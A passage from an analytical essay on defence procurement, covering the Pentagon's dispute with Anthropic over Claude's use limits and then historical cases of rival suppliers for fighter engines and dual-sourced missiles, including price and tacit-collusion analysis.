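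The rulings differ partly because they apply different laws. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", and Lin held that a supplier does not become an adversary by insisting on contract terms. The law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The judges also understood the military operation differently. Lin found only that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use while talking to a contractor, and that Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. Katsas wrote that the episode left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

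Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

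### Moving the classified work

The new agreements did not immediately give the department a working replacement. In March, US Central Command still used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept. Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work on Maven, Palantir's military data system, had moved months earlier. The whole change therefore took more than six months, although the California injunction had suspended the original deadline.

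Michael said the change had "been great". He said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had an interest in the change succeeding, and the department has not published any measurements to support his account.

The government also kept talking to Anthropic about Mythos, a model with advanced cyber capabilities that the company announced in April. Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials, and news reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had begun to deploy it. On 1 May, Michael said that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk but that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). Officials had cut Anthropic off where other labs could replace it, and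 they may have kept talking about Mythos because they thought no other lab could match it at the time.

### What each side could do without a deal

In any negotiation, a side that would do well without a deal can refuse more. Suppose Claude without limits is worth *V* to the department, the limits reduce that value by *L*, and the department's best alternative is worth *A*. The department should accept the limits if *V* − *L* is greater than *A*, or in other words if

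*L* < *V* − *A*.

As the alternative to Claude improves, the department will tolerate less restriction. Suppose, for illustration, that Claude is worth 100 to the department without the limits and 90 with them.

| The department's best alternative | Its value | What the department does |
|---|---|---|
| No comparable model | 20 | Accepts Claude with the limits |
| A rival's model, slightly worse than Claude, with no limits | 95 | Leaves Anthropic |
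| The same rival's model with the same limits | 85 | Accepts Claude with the limits |

A rival therefore weakens a lab's ability to hold its limits only if the rival's model is good enough and the rival insists on fewer limits. If every lab insisted on the same two limits, the department could still make them compete on price and quality, but switching labs would not get it looser limits.

In autumn 2025 the department's position on its classified networks was close to the first row of the table. By September 2026, if Michael's account is right, it had good alternatives, although it is unclear on what terms. At the time of the ultimatum it was somewhere in between, with one deal just reported and others about to follow. The phase-out made it less risky to break off talks at what looks like an early stage, because the department could keep using Claude while it installed the replacements.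 Trump also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. Amodei's earlier offers to help with a handover had also made it easier for the department to leave.

Anthropic could easily have survived losing its award, but the designation threatened much more of its revenue. The company told the California court that, if the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the department. It expected its total revenue for 2026 to fall by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the measures. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency.

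The department therefore put pressure on Anthropic in two ways. It could leave more easily because Anthropic had rivals, and the designation gave Anthropic more to lose by refusing. Only the first is a normal result of having several suppliers, but the two are connected because a threat to blacklist a sole supplier would be hard to believe.

Officials hoped the new deals would make Anthropic drop its objections, according to press reports that Warren cited, but in late November the company was still fighting the designation in court. Anthropic had given up most of its other restrictions during the talks, but competition may have had little to do with that, because the department was already demanding their removal before it announced any rival for the classified networks. Anthropic could also afford to hold out because most of its customers have no connection with the military. A lab that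 relied on government work for half its income would probably have found it much harder to refuse.

### OpenAI's terms compared with Anthropic's

OpenAI says its signed agreement contains limits much like the two Anthropic wanted. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, told The Intercept that the agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems and "high-stakes automated decisions".

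| | What Anthropic asked for | What OpenAI says it has |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No use to direct autonomous weapons systems |
| Other decisions | No further limit by the end of the talks | No high-stakes automated decisions |
| General rule | Other lawful uses allowed | All lawful purposes, with stated restrictions |
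| Means of enforcement | Contract terms; Anthropic cannot see how the department uses Claude | Contract terms, plus controls that OpenAI runs on its own cloud service and its own cleared staff |

If the similar phrases mean the same thing, OpenAI obtained at least as much as Anthropic had asked for, on the same day the government banned Anthropic for asking. The department may have objected less to the limits than to Anthropic's public criticism, as Lin concluded. Or it may not have wanted to ask a company for exceptions, and obtained a different arrangement from OpenAI. Or OpenAI's limits may be weaker than they sound.

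The last possibility depends on how the contract defines its terms. Warren points out that no law forbids the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war, and that it regularly buys commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data. A clause that forbids only unlawful surveillance would let the department analyse those datasets with AI, which an outright ban on mass surveillance might prevent. The department's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department can rewrite it, so a contract that merely refers to the directive would give less protection than one with its own rule.

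Nobody outside the negotiations can settle this from the published text, because parts of it are redacted and the documents for Google and xAI are still missing. Amodei told his staff on 27 February that the protections in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater", but he had an interest in saying so because Anthropic had just lost the work to OpenAI. OpenAI has an equally strong interest in saying the opposite. Warren asked Hegseth whether OpenAI's terms had changed between 28 February and 1 May.

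### Who should decide what is allowed

The department mainly argues that elected officials and their appointees should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that "operational control" belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage. Some critics of the designation accept part of this argument. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, agreed that Claude poses "some concerning vendor reliability issues" from the government's point of view, but concluded that the designation went beyond what the law authorises.

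Michael also argued that it was a mistake, "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", for the Pentagon to rely on one model, because the leading model changes every month or so and troops could have been left with one that had fallen behind. This is a good reason to add suppliers, whatever one thinks of Anthropic's limits. It is also a reason to keep Anthropic, since excluding any leading lab weakens the department's protection against being left with an inferior model.

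Critics fear that a buyer with several suppliers will shop for the weakest limits. Hegseth gave them some evidence when he contrasted Anthropic with vendors that had never raised such concerns. Warren wrote that the department appeared to be using its talks with other suppliers to pressure Anthropic into removing its limits. There is fairly good evidence that the department intended this, but whether it got weaker limits as a result is unknown because the terms are unpublished.

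If the September ruling stands, other labs will also have more to lose by refusing the government's terms. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, criticised the ruling for widening the range of conduct that counts as a supply-chain risk (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)). A lab that refuses a customer's terms ordinarily risks losing that contract. If it also risks exclusion from every other defence supplier's work, it has a much stronger reason to give way, and it may not ask for a limit on military use at all.

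### What this has to do with model safety

The dispute was about use limits, so it provides little evidence on whether competition makes models more or less reliable. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models, and Hegseth did not say on 24 February that Claude was unsafe. The department may have gained or lost reliability when it moved its work to ChatGPT and Grok, but it has published no error rates from before and after the change. Michael's remarks were about speed and what users liked.

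According to the California court, the department's staff and outside cloud companies test every new Claude model with prompts that imitate real work, and compare its answers with earlier baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. The department must approve the model before anyone can use it in operations, so this is a kind of safety check, although the published contract terms do not mention one. The pass mark is not public. It is unclear whether the replacement models went through the same tests, or whether the hurry to replace Claude shortened them.

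A use limit can still affect how much harm an unreliable model does. A model that misidentifies one target in a hundred is far more dangerous when a weapon acts on its answers directly than when a person checks them first. Dropping Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would therefore increase the risk even if the model stayed the same.

The episode may also discourage labs from telling the buyer about their models' weaknesses. In January Amodei wrote to Michael that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of "these particular models", including their "edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic then lost its place to suppliers that Hegseth praised for never raising the same concerns. Other labs could reasonably conclude that it is safer to say less, though no direct evidence yet shows that any has done so.

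The appeals ruling gives labs that want to avoid Anthropic's fate a reason to remove trained refusals from their military models, including some that prevent misuse. Katsas counted the restrictions trained into Claude as part of the evidence against Anthropic. One of his examples was training that makes the model unable to help build biological or nuclear weapons, though he did not suggest that this safeguard was the problem.

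## Fighter jet engines: what a second supplier did for reliability

In the 1980s the US Air Force brought in a second supplier of fighter engines, mainly because the first supplier's engine was unreliable. The F-15 and F-16 fighters both used Pratt and Whitney's F100 engine, which stalled in flight, wore out early and needed constant maintenance. The Air Force paid General Electric (GE) to develop an alternative, the F110, and from 1984 it divided its orders between the two companies every year. Both companies then supplied much more reliable engines. Rivalry was only one possible cause, because the Air Force was also paying for repairs to the F100 throughout.

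### What went wrong with the F100

The F100 met its main requirement by producing eight pounds of thrust per pound of weight, twice as much as the best earlier fighter engines. Pratt's engineers had warned that the engine would be expensive to maintain, and Air Force officials told them to leave that problem until they had achieved the thrust, according to Camm's *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines* (1993), a study for RAND.

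Two problems appeared after the engine entered service in 1974. One was the "stall-stagnation," in which disturbed air upset the flow over the compressor blades and the pilot had to shut the engine down and restart it in flight. An F-15 pilot could rely on a second engine, but the F-16 has only one. Drewes reports in *The Air Force and the Great Engine War* (1987) that the F-15 fleet had experienced 223 stall-stagnations by July 1977.

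The other problem was wear. The Air Force had tested the engine mainly for long hours at high speed, but the heating and cooling from each throttle movement did more damage to the parts. The design allowed for 1,765 full-throttle movements over the engine's life, and pilots were on course to make 10,360. The F100 contract did not require this kind of durability, although the same Air Force division included a durability requirement when it ordered a bomber engine from GE four months later.

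Pratt argued that it had met the specification and that the Air Force should pay for any further changes. The Air Force had weakened its position in 1975, when it settled Pratt's claims for inflation and agreed to drop a clause on correcting deficiencies. Pratt was wary of such clauses because it had lost $250 million on engines for the Boeing 747 after guaranteeing enough thrust for an aircraft that kept getting heavier. Air Force leaders complained that they met Pratt's lawyers when they wanted to meet its engineers. They once arranged to see the engineers at an Atlanta airport hotel without telling the company's top management.

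### Paying for a rival

GE had lost the competitions to supply engines for the F-14, F-15 and F-16. In 1975 it used at least $20 million of its own money to build a demonstration engine based on its engine for the B-1 bomber. The Air Force gave it a development contract in 1979, at first worth $79.7 million. Pratt lobbied Congress to cut the funding, but this strengthened support for GE inside the Air Force.

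Congress's auditor, the GAO, was doubtful about the programme. Its *Is The Joint Air Force/Navy Alternate Engine Program Workable?* (1980) pointed out that GE's engine would have flown only about 200 hours by the time officials had to decide on it in 1981. It recommended ending the programme unless the Pentagon made it more realistic.

The F110 cost the Air Force about $330 million to develop, and Pratt's improved engine, the F100-PW-220, cost about $227 million. A completely new engine would have cost about $1.5 billion. Both companies kept the cost down by modifying engines they already had.

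In February 1984 the Air Force gave GE 75% of the first year's order and Pratt the other 25%. GAO's *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* found that splitting the order cost more than giving all of it to either company. The Air Force accepted the extra cost because it expected later savings and more responsive suppliers. Pratt's share rose to 46% the next year, fell to 44%, and then reached 55% for fiscal 1988.

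### What improved

Camm compares both new engines with the version of the F100 that the Air Force used as its baseline.

| | Earlier F100 | GE's F110 | Pratt's improved F100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall-stagnations per 1,000 flight hours | 0.2–1 | 0 | 0–0.05 |
| Fuel pump failures per 100,000 flight hours | 0.9 | 0.05–0.1 | 0.1–0.2 |
| Engine removals per 1,000 flight hours | 7.3 | 3.0–4.0 | 3.6–4.4 |
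| Maintenance hours per flight hour | 8.5 | 3.3–4.3 | 4.0–4.6 |
| Cost per flight hour | $585 | $215–315 | $285–345 |
| Life of the hottest parts, in throttle cycles | 1,800 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

These figures date from 1986, the year the new engines reached squadrons, so they probably rest largely on tests and forecasts. But a 1990 chart in Air & Space Forces Magazine supports them. It rated the new engines twice as reliable and easy to maintain as the old ones, and showed that pilots no longer had to restrict throttle use.

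The effect on price is less clear. According to Camm, the yearly competitions cut engine prices only slightly. Gansler, Lucyshyn and Vorhis (2011), in *Impact of Continuous Competition on Operations and Support Costs*, cite a GAO estimate that the first four years of competition saved 21% of the engines' lifetime cost, and a programme office estimate of $2–3 billion in net savings. They prefer a much larger figure, $7.96 billion in operating and support costs alone. The same table lists a saving of $2.13 billion on engine purchases in 1988. But the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pratt & Whitney No. 1 in Air Force Engine Orders* that the Air Force expected to spend only about $1 billion on that year's engines. Saving $2.13 billion would have required a price cut of about two-thirds, which makes the $7.96 billion figure hard to believe.

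Air Force and company staff agreed that the most important effect was on the suppliers' behavior. Contracts for complex equipment need constant small changes, and the Air Force now got many of them free or on better terms. The officials who managed GE's contract thought the company became less responsive after its early success. This is evidence that the threat of losing work mattered, because GE slackened when that threat was weakest.

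### Why rivalry rewarded reliability

Competition could improve engine reliability because the Air Force could see when an engine failed. A pilot cannot miss a stall that forces a restart, and a mechanic knows when an engine has to come off the aircraft. Small faults were also early signs of dangerous ones. From March 1979, mechanics used a flexible optical probe to look for cracked turbine blades, and by late November they had replaced worn blades and vanes in 174 engines, in many cases probably before the parts broke.

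The Air Force also kept its own records, so the evidence on reliability did not depend only on what the suppliers chose to report. It flew some of the first F110s more intensively than the rest of the fleet and watched them closely to find problems early. It ran a similar two-year trial of 41 Pratt engines with new digital controls.

The Air Force then used warranties to make companies pay for engine failures. It asked each company to cover the hottest parts for 3,000 throttle cycles or eight years, and to repair engines that lost more than 2% of their thrust. Each company also had to name the rate of engine removals it expected across the fleet. It would pay $25,000 for every removal above that rate and receive $25,000 for every one below it. For example, a company that named a rate of 4 removals per 1,000 flight hours would expect 400 removals over 100,000 hours. If there were 460, it would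 owe 60 × $25,000 = $1.5 million.

A company could protect itself by naming a high rate or charging more for the warranty, but either would weaken its bid against its rival's. According to *Competition in Defense Acquisitions* (Gansler, Lucyshyn and Arendt, 2009), Pratt at first asked $53 million for a warranty on about $130 million worth of engines, while GE added only 5% to its price. Congress refused to pay Pratt's price, and in later rounds Pratt charged about the same as GE.

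Finally, each year's order depended on the offers the companies made that year. Pratt's share recovered from 25% to 46% because it improved its warranty and reliability, according to the Los Angeles Times article *GE Still Top Engine Builder for Air Force*. Neither new engine was yet in squadron service when the Air Force made that award, so service records could influence only later awards, and officials must have relied on tests and on what each company was willing to guarantee.

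The companies also had little to gain from rushing. They were competing for shares of a long series of orders, and the Air Force would not field an engine until it had passed tests at the Air Force's own centres. When GE fell behind on its testing, the Air Force postponed the final check of the design from September 1984 to January 1985. But it took some risk to protect the production schedule: it approved purchases of slow-to-make parts before the check was complete.

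### How much of the improvement came from rivalry

Camm found that nobody could offer quantitative evidence of the competition's effect. Some of the improvement came too early for the competition to have caused it. Stalls of all kinds fell from 9 per 1,000 engine flight hours in early 1976 to 4.1 by the end of 1977, more than a year before GE had a contract. Pratt and the Air Force had found ways to reduce the pressure in the afterburner when a stall began. In February 1979 the Air Force's chief of staff told Congress that stall-stagnation in the F-16 was "nonexistent" in the flight conditions that mattered.

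Estimates of the gain in durability also depend on the starting point. Gansler and colleagues credit the competition with extending the interval between major overhauls from 900 throttle cycles to 4,000. But according to Camm, the interval had already reached 1,250 cycles by 1979, five years before the first split award.

The government budgeted $681 million for improvements to the F100 between 1974 and 1985, and had committed $419 million of that by the end of 1980, according to Drewes. This programme repaid Pratt's costs plus a fee, and it produced the longer-lasting core of Pratt's new engine. A separate government contract supported the digital control that helped prevent stalls. In 1980 the Air Force and Navy fully expected such fixes to work by 1981, and planned to cancel GE's engine once they did.

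Even GE's advantage came partly from a government requirement. Its engine lasted well because it was based on the B-1 engine, and the Air Force had set durability requirements for that engine in 1970. By the early 1980s the Air Force also had better methods for predicting when parts would fail, tests that imitated real missions, and a permanent office of engine specialists. Both companies resisted the most intensive use of the new methods. They made money from spare parts, so they had a reason not to make engines last too long. Air Force officials believed competition alone could not overcome this incentive.

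Funding alone had not been enough either. The Air Force had paid for improvements for years and often wondered why it was not getting more for its money. Pratt had useful fixes under development, but it did not write the specification that combined them into one engine until June 1983, a month after the Air Force issued its final request for competing bids. After losing most of the first order, Pratt changed its management and became easier to deal with. The competition therefore probably did more to get existing fixes into service on good terms than to prompt new ones. Even if Pratt had never changed, the Air Force would also have gained from being able to buy a more reliable engine from GE.

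The warranties' contribution is harder to judge. People who worked on the engines said the designs would have been the same without the warranties. Camm found this difficult to believe but could not disprove it. Elsewhere, warranties were usually a poor purchase. GAO's *Weapons Acquisition* (1996) estimated that the US military spent about $271 million a year on them and got back about five cents for every dollar. The engine warranties may have been most useful before anything broke, because the Air Force could infer from each company's asking price how reliable the company expected its engine to be.

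### The second engine for the F-35

Supporters of a second engine for the F-35 fighter hoped to repeat this success. Pratt had already won the work with its F135, but in 1996 Congress ordered an alternative, which became the F136, made by GE and Rolls-Royce. The Pentagon awarded GE a $2.4 billion development contract in 2005 and withdrew its support four months later. Congress kept restoring the money until it agreed to end the programme in 2011, according to *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was* (2025), an article in a defence acquisition journal.

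The two sides disagreed about whether competition could save enough to cover the cost of the second engine, which an Air Force general put at $4.3 billion up to 2015. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Thinking About an “Engine War”* (2009) reported three official estimates of the saving needed to break even: 12% from GAO, 25% from the Pentagon's cost analysts and 40% from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. The 21% saving that GAO estimated for the 1980s is above the first figure but below the other two, though the estimates do not all cover the same costs. The Pentagon's cost analysts and the institute also concluded that the Pentagon was unlikely to save money unless the companies competed for long-term maintenance as well as engine sales.

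Opponents added that two different engines need two sets of spare parts and have two sets of faults. Most studies concluded that the second engine would add billions of dollars to lifetime costs, plus one-time costs of up to $4 billion, according to CSBA's *Keep the Process Natural*. Supporters replied that the F-35 might make up 95% of US manned fighters by 2035, so one serious engine fault could ground most of the force. The Pentagon's cost analysts doubted the savings but saw other benefits, because they expected the F-35 to need more thrust eventually, and Pratt's engine was already close to its temperature limits.

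The Air Force had a stronger case for a second engine in the 1980s. That engine cost far less to develop than the F136, even allowing for inflation, and the first engine had years of recorded failures. In 2009 the F135 had only typical development problems. The F136 never went into production, so nobody can tell whether it would have made the F135 more reliable.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI models

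The Air Force was better able to reward reliability because engine failures were visible, it recorded them, warranties put a price on them, and they could affect the next year's orders. Nobody has tested whether the same conditions would improve AI models, so any comparison is an inference from engines.

Users of GenAI.mil can spot some of a model's mistakes but will miss others, such as a plausible but wrong summary. A model that behaves badly only in rare circumstances may also give no advance warning of the kind a cracked turbine blade gives in an engine. Competition between suppliers should therefore reduce the faults users notice more than the ones they miss.

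The Pentagon could record failures on the platform, but the results it has announced cover use, not errors. The record would also go out of date quickly. The Air Force bought the same engine designs for several years, whereas the Pentagon's research chief says the leading AI model changes every month or so. A lab could reasonably argue that last year's errors are weak evidence about the model it is selling now.

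The published terms of the Pentagon's AI agreements include no penalty for failure. The last condition is partly met, because the department has shown that it can move work from one lab to another within months. But it moved its classified work away from Anthropic in a dispute over limits on how its models could be used, and it has not said that it divides work among the labs according to how often their models fail.

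## Missiles made by two suppliers: prices and collusion

The Air Force bought two different engines from two companies. For missiles, the Pentagon often had two companies build the same design, so the original maker had to teach a rival how to build it. Researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether this lowered prices. Two suppliers that share an order can keep the price up without agreeing to, and they might hold back on safety in the same way.

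### Teaching a rival to build the same missile

A missile normally has one maker. According to the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), the company that develops the missile then sells the Pentagon a batch every year without competition. Under dual sourcing, the Pentagon sets up a second maker, and the two bid each year for the larger share. In a leader-follower arrangement, the original maker (the leader) must give the new one (the follower) "assistance and know-how", according to US procurement rules quoted by Wydler, Chang and Schultz (2012) in *Continuous Competition as an Approach to Maximize Performance*.

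*Dual-Source Procurement in the Tomahawk Program*, a RAND study by Birkler and Large, describes how the office in charge of the Tomahawk cruise missile sought second suppliers for the missile's main parts. Williams International, a small company that had never made engines in large numbers, was reluctant to license its engine to a competitor. It agreed after officials threatened to start a new engine programme. Williams chose the second supplier, with the office's approval, and was to receive a 12% fee on every engine that supplier built.

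Litton, which made the navigation unit, kept more control. It agreed to license the unit, but would include several parts, among them the critical gyroscope and accelerometer, only if the follower was another division of Litton. The office accepted Litton's Canadian company as the follower, so the government got a second factory with the same owner as the first.

General Dynamics built the Tomahawk's airframe and McDonnell Douglas built its guidance system. The office wanted one company to give a warranty on the whole missile, but General Dynamics would not vouch for McDonnell Douglas's guidance. The office then asked each company to teach the other its half of the work, so that both could build complete missiles. Talks went slowly at first, but both companies agreed after the office established that it could bring in a third company, because neither owned the rights to the important parts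 of its own design.

The contract rewarded the two companies for exchanging technology on schedule. It guaranteed each company 30% of every year's order and left them to compete for the other 40%. If they kept to the schedule, each was guaranteed 40% in the first two years. If they missed it, they could lose work, and the government would withhold some of the payments for missiles they were already building. Even so, neither was ready to bid for the whole missile in 1984, and competition began a year late.

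The two companies that shared the most each had something to learn from the other, and the office could have replaced them. Litton kept its most valuable knowledge to itself because it owned the rights and the office ruled out paying for a different design. Forced sharing may also discourage a company from investing in its next design. Thomas Lyon, an economist who studied missile contracts, left that question open in *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement* (2000).

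### What the Tomahawk competition saved

Prices fell slowly at first. In constant dollars, a Tomahawk cost an average of $1.04 million in 1985, the first year of bidding, and $0.96 million in 1986. In 1987 McDonnell Douglas bid about 15% less than General Dynamics and won 60% of the order. General Dynamics cut its airframe price by 35% the next year and won 70%. McDonnell Douglas then cut its price again to win back the larger share, and by 1989 the average price was $0.56 million.

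Some of that fall would have happened with one supplier, because companies get better at making a missile as they make more of them. Analysts estimate this effect with a learning curve, in which the cost of a missile falls by a fixed percentage each time total output doubles. They fit the curve to prices from before the competition, extend it to later years, and count the gap between the curve and the actual price as the saving from competition. Birkler and Large compared three such estimates for the Tomahawk.

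| Source of the estimate | Saving up to 1987 | Missiles needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk project office, 1987 | $176 million | 130 |
| Pentagon programme analysts, 1986 | $46 million | 1,400 |
| General Dynamics, 1988 | $18 million | 1,400 |

Estimates for the whole programme ranged from $433 million, by General Dynamics, to about $1.5 billion, based on the project office's figures.

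Small changes to the assumed cost curve make a large difference to the estimated saving from competition. The project office assumed that a single supplier's cost per missile would fall to 87.1% of its earlier level each time total production doubled. After twelve doublings, or about 4,100 missiles, a missile would cost 0.871¹² = 19.1% as much as the first. At 86.1%, it would cost 16.6% as much as the first, which is 13% cheaper. The office got 87.1% from the first two batches. Using all four batches made before the competition gives 86.1% and cuts the estimated saving by about $500 million. The office had a reason to leave out the third and fourth batches, since companies that knew a competition was coming may already have been lowering their prices, but no data can show which curve a single supplier would have followed.

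Birkler and Large concluded that the competition saved money but that the amount "will always be indeterminate". They thought the Tomahawk was an unusually good candidate for competition. Adding a second producer cost less than 2% of the expected production cost, and the yearly orders were large enough to keep two factories reasonably busy. General Dynamics had also forecast only modest price cuts for itself as a sole supplier, which made it easy to show a saving.

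### Why the savings studies disagree

The saving from competition that officials have quoted most often is 25%. Boger, Greer and Liao (1989), in *Competition in Defense Acquisition*, trace it to 1965, when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told a congressional committee that GAO had evidence of savings of about 25% or more. Those savings were on repeat orders for items that had previously had one supplier. Opening such an order to competition need not mean splitting it between two suppliers, so the figure is weak evidence about dual sourcing.

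A table in Gansler and colleagues lists a saving of exactly 25% for Scherer in 1964, McNamara in 1965 and RAND in 1968, but gives no number of programmes for any of them. These may therefore not be three independent findings. The savings in the table's ten later studies, from 1969 to 1979, range from 12% to 52%.

GAO was much less confident when it examined dual sourcing itself in *Cost Effectiveness Of Dual Sourcing For Production Price Competition Is Uncertain* (1984). Its auditors confirmed that 27 of the 55 defence items they sampled had two suppliers in 1981, but the buying offices could produce a cost-benefit analysis for only one. That analysis showed a possible loss to the Air Force of between $600,000 and $4.6 million. Officials had not thought such analyses necessary because they had set up the second suppliers mainly to have enough factories in wartime.

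GAO also doubted an Army estimate that dual sourcing had saved an average of 10.8% on 16 weapons and electronic systems. The estimate left out the government's administrative costs, which came to more than 2.9% on one missile programme. But GAO found some signs of real competition. The less experienced suppliers offered the lower price on half the items, and a Navy official thought merely showing interest in a second source may have led the maker of the Harm missile to offer a better price.

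Boger and colleagues tried to explain why some programmes saved money and others lost it, using seven programmes with verifiable data. Three had saved between 19% and 26%, and four had lost between 5% and 71%. The aerospace industry was using an average of 64% to 76% of its capacity during the programmes that saved money, and 82% to 92% during those that lost it.

Busy companies can bid cautiously. In Boger and colleagues' example, a contractor has an even chance of doing a job for $98,000 or less, and a 75% chance for $110,000 or less. It would add 10% for profit and bid $107,800 if it needed the work, or $121,000 if it did not. Seven programmes are too few to rule out other explanations, especially as most of the busy years fell during the Vietnam War.

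The most negative result comes from an economics thesis at Virginia Tech. *A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department* (Falk, 1990) examined prices for four missile programmes and found that dual sourcing had lost money in all of them. The result depended on how far a company would have cut its price for a larger order. Dual sourcing looks worse if a sole supplier would have charged much less per missile for making all of them.

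*The effects of competition on defense contractor pricing behavior* (1988), an earlier Virginia Tech study of five parts of the Sidewinder missile, reports that the original maker cut its prices faster after a second supplier arrived. This seems to contradict the previous result, but both could be right. The government can still lose money overall if the second factory and the smaller production runs cost more than the price cuts save.

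In *Does Dual Sourcing Lower Procurement Costs?*, Lyon (2006) followed a group of tactical missiles over time. The Pentagon was more likely to use a second supplier after the first had shown quality problems, and where the suppliers would probably have found it hard to coordinate their prices. Simple price comparisons ignore how the missiles were chosen for dual sourcing. After correcting for this, Lyon found that dual sourcing lowered costs significantly.

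Lyon's 2000 paper found no apparent saving on simple missiles. For the average complex missile, unit costs were lower by the seventh year of dual sourcing, but he left open whether this was enough to pay for transferring the technology. His work is probably the best evidence that a second supplier can save money, but it suggests that the buyer should expect savings only on a complex missile it will buy for many years.

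Later reviews are more favourable, but they seem to rely on much the same evidence. Gansler and colleagues cite Lyon for net savings of about 20% across 14 missile programmes between 1975 and 1995. Wydler and colleagues attribute the same figures to "various studies". A 2023 opinion article in Breaking Defense called for a return to second sources and said they had brought improvements and savings in "at least 14 tactical missile programs". If these are the same 14, the article treated an average saving as a saving in every programme.

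### How two bidders can raise the price without an agreement

In 1989, Anton and Yao found "collusive features" in split awards. An example shows how these can arise. Suppose either of two companies can make a whole order of missiles for 100, or half of it for 45. Splitting the order is cheaper, because the two halves cost 90 in total. If the buyer gives everything to the lower bidder, the companies undercut each other until the price falls to 100 and neither makes a profit.

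Now suppose the buyer will also accept a split at a total price of *p*, with half going to each company. Each makes a profit of *p*/2 − 45. Either could instead take the whole order by bidding just under *p*, for a profit of almost *p* − 100. A company is content with its half as long as

*p*/2 − 45 ≥ *p* − 100,

which means that *p* can be as high as 110.

| Total price of the order | Profit from making half | Profit from undercutting to make it all |
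|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0 |
| 105 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 110 | 10 | 10 |
| 115 | 12.5 | 15 |

At a price of 110, the buyer pays 10 more than it would under winner-take-all bidding, even though the missiles cost 10 less to make, so the companies' combined profit is 20 higher.

The two companies can do this without a secret agreement. Suppose each asks 55 for half the order and 110 for all of it. A company that asks more than 55 for its half prevents the split, and one that asks less earns less. A company also gains nothing by trying to win the whole order, as the table shows. Each therefore does best by asking 55 if it expects the other to do the same. Antitrust law is mainly about agreements, so it may not cover this behaviour.

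The companies can coordinate on price without knowing each other's costs. In Anton and Yao's 1992 model, where each company's costs are private, the price when the contract is split is the same whatever those costs are.

The price in the example is the highest that the companies could sustain, and a well-informed buyer can pay less. One remedy in *Split-award procurement auctions with uncertain scale economies* is to set a maximum price for the split. If the buyer refused to pay more than 50 for each half, the order would cost 100 and each company would still make a profit of 5.

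The result also depends on each half of the order being cheap to make. If each half cost 55, the companies would need at least 110 to cover their costs, and at that price either would rather undercut the other and make the whole order. This may often be the case for missiles, because small production runs are expensive. But the Pentagon often promised each company a minimum share, so neither could take the whole order, and each could overcharge for its minimum share.

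Boger and colleagues found signs of this in one contractor's bids for a major weapon they did not name. The contractor asked far more for the smallest share, 20%, than its earlier prices would justify. Its inflation-adjusted prices also rose in the second year, when experience should have lowered them. Boger and colleagues called the company that got the minimum share a "happy loser", because either company could charge a high price for it.

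*Split-award procurement auctions* also includes all the bids from two contractors in three yearly competitions to supply a missile. Such bids are rarely public. Each company quoted a price for the whole order and for various shares of it. Procurement officials had worried that the suppliers were "gaming" them.

| Year | Company A's share | Price the buyer paid | Lowest offer for the whole order | Extra cost of the split |
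|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.3% | $500 million | $404 million | 24% |
| 2 | 66% | $548 million | $480 million | 14% |
| 3 | 42.9% | $428 million | $382 million | 12% |

In the first year, company A would have made the last 13.7% of the order for an extra $48 million, but the buyer paid company B $144 million for it. The companies could then see that the buyer would pay extra to split the order. By the third year, the four ways of splitting the order differed in price by less than half a per cent, so the buyer would have saved almost nothing by favouring either company.

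The bids fit the theory, but they come from only one programme and do not prove that the companies coordinated. Keeping a second factory open may also have been worth the extra cost. *Dual Sourcing in Repeated Procurement Competitions* (Klotz and Chatterjee, 1995) models two successive contests in which entry is expensive and suppliers learn by producing, and finds that splitting the work sometimes reduces the expected cost.

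Coordination on the split did not stop prices from falling. The buyer paid 22% less in the third year than in the second for the same number of missiles. Two suppliers can coordinate without talking, but they do not always do so. After 1987, the Tomahawk's makers cut their prices sharply to take work from each other, even though each had a guaranteed share.

### Collusion and teaming among defence suppliers

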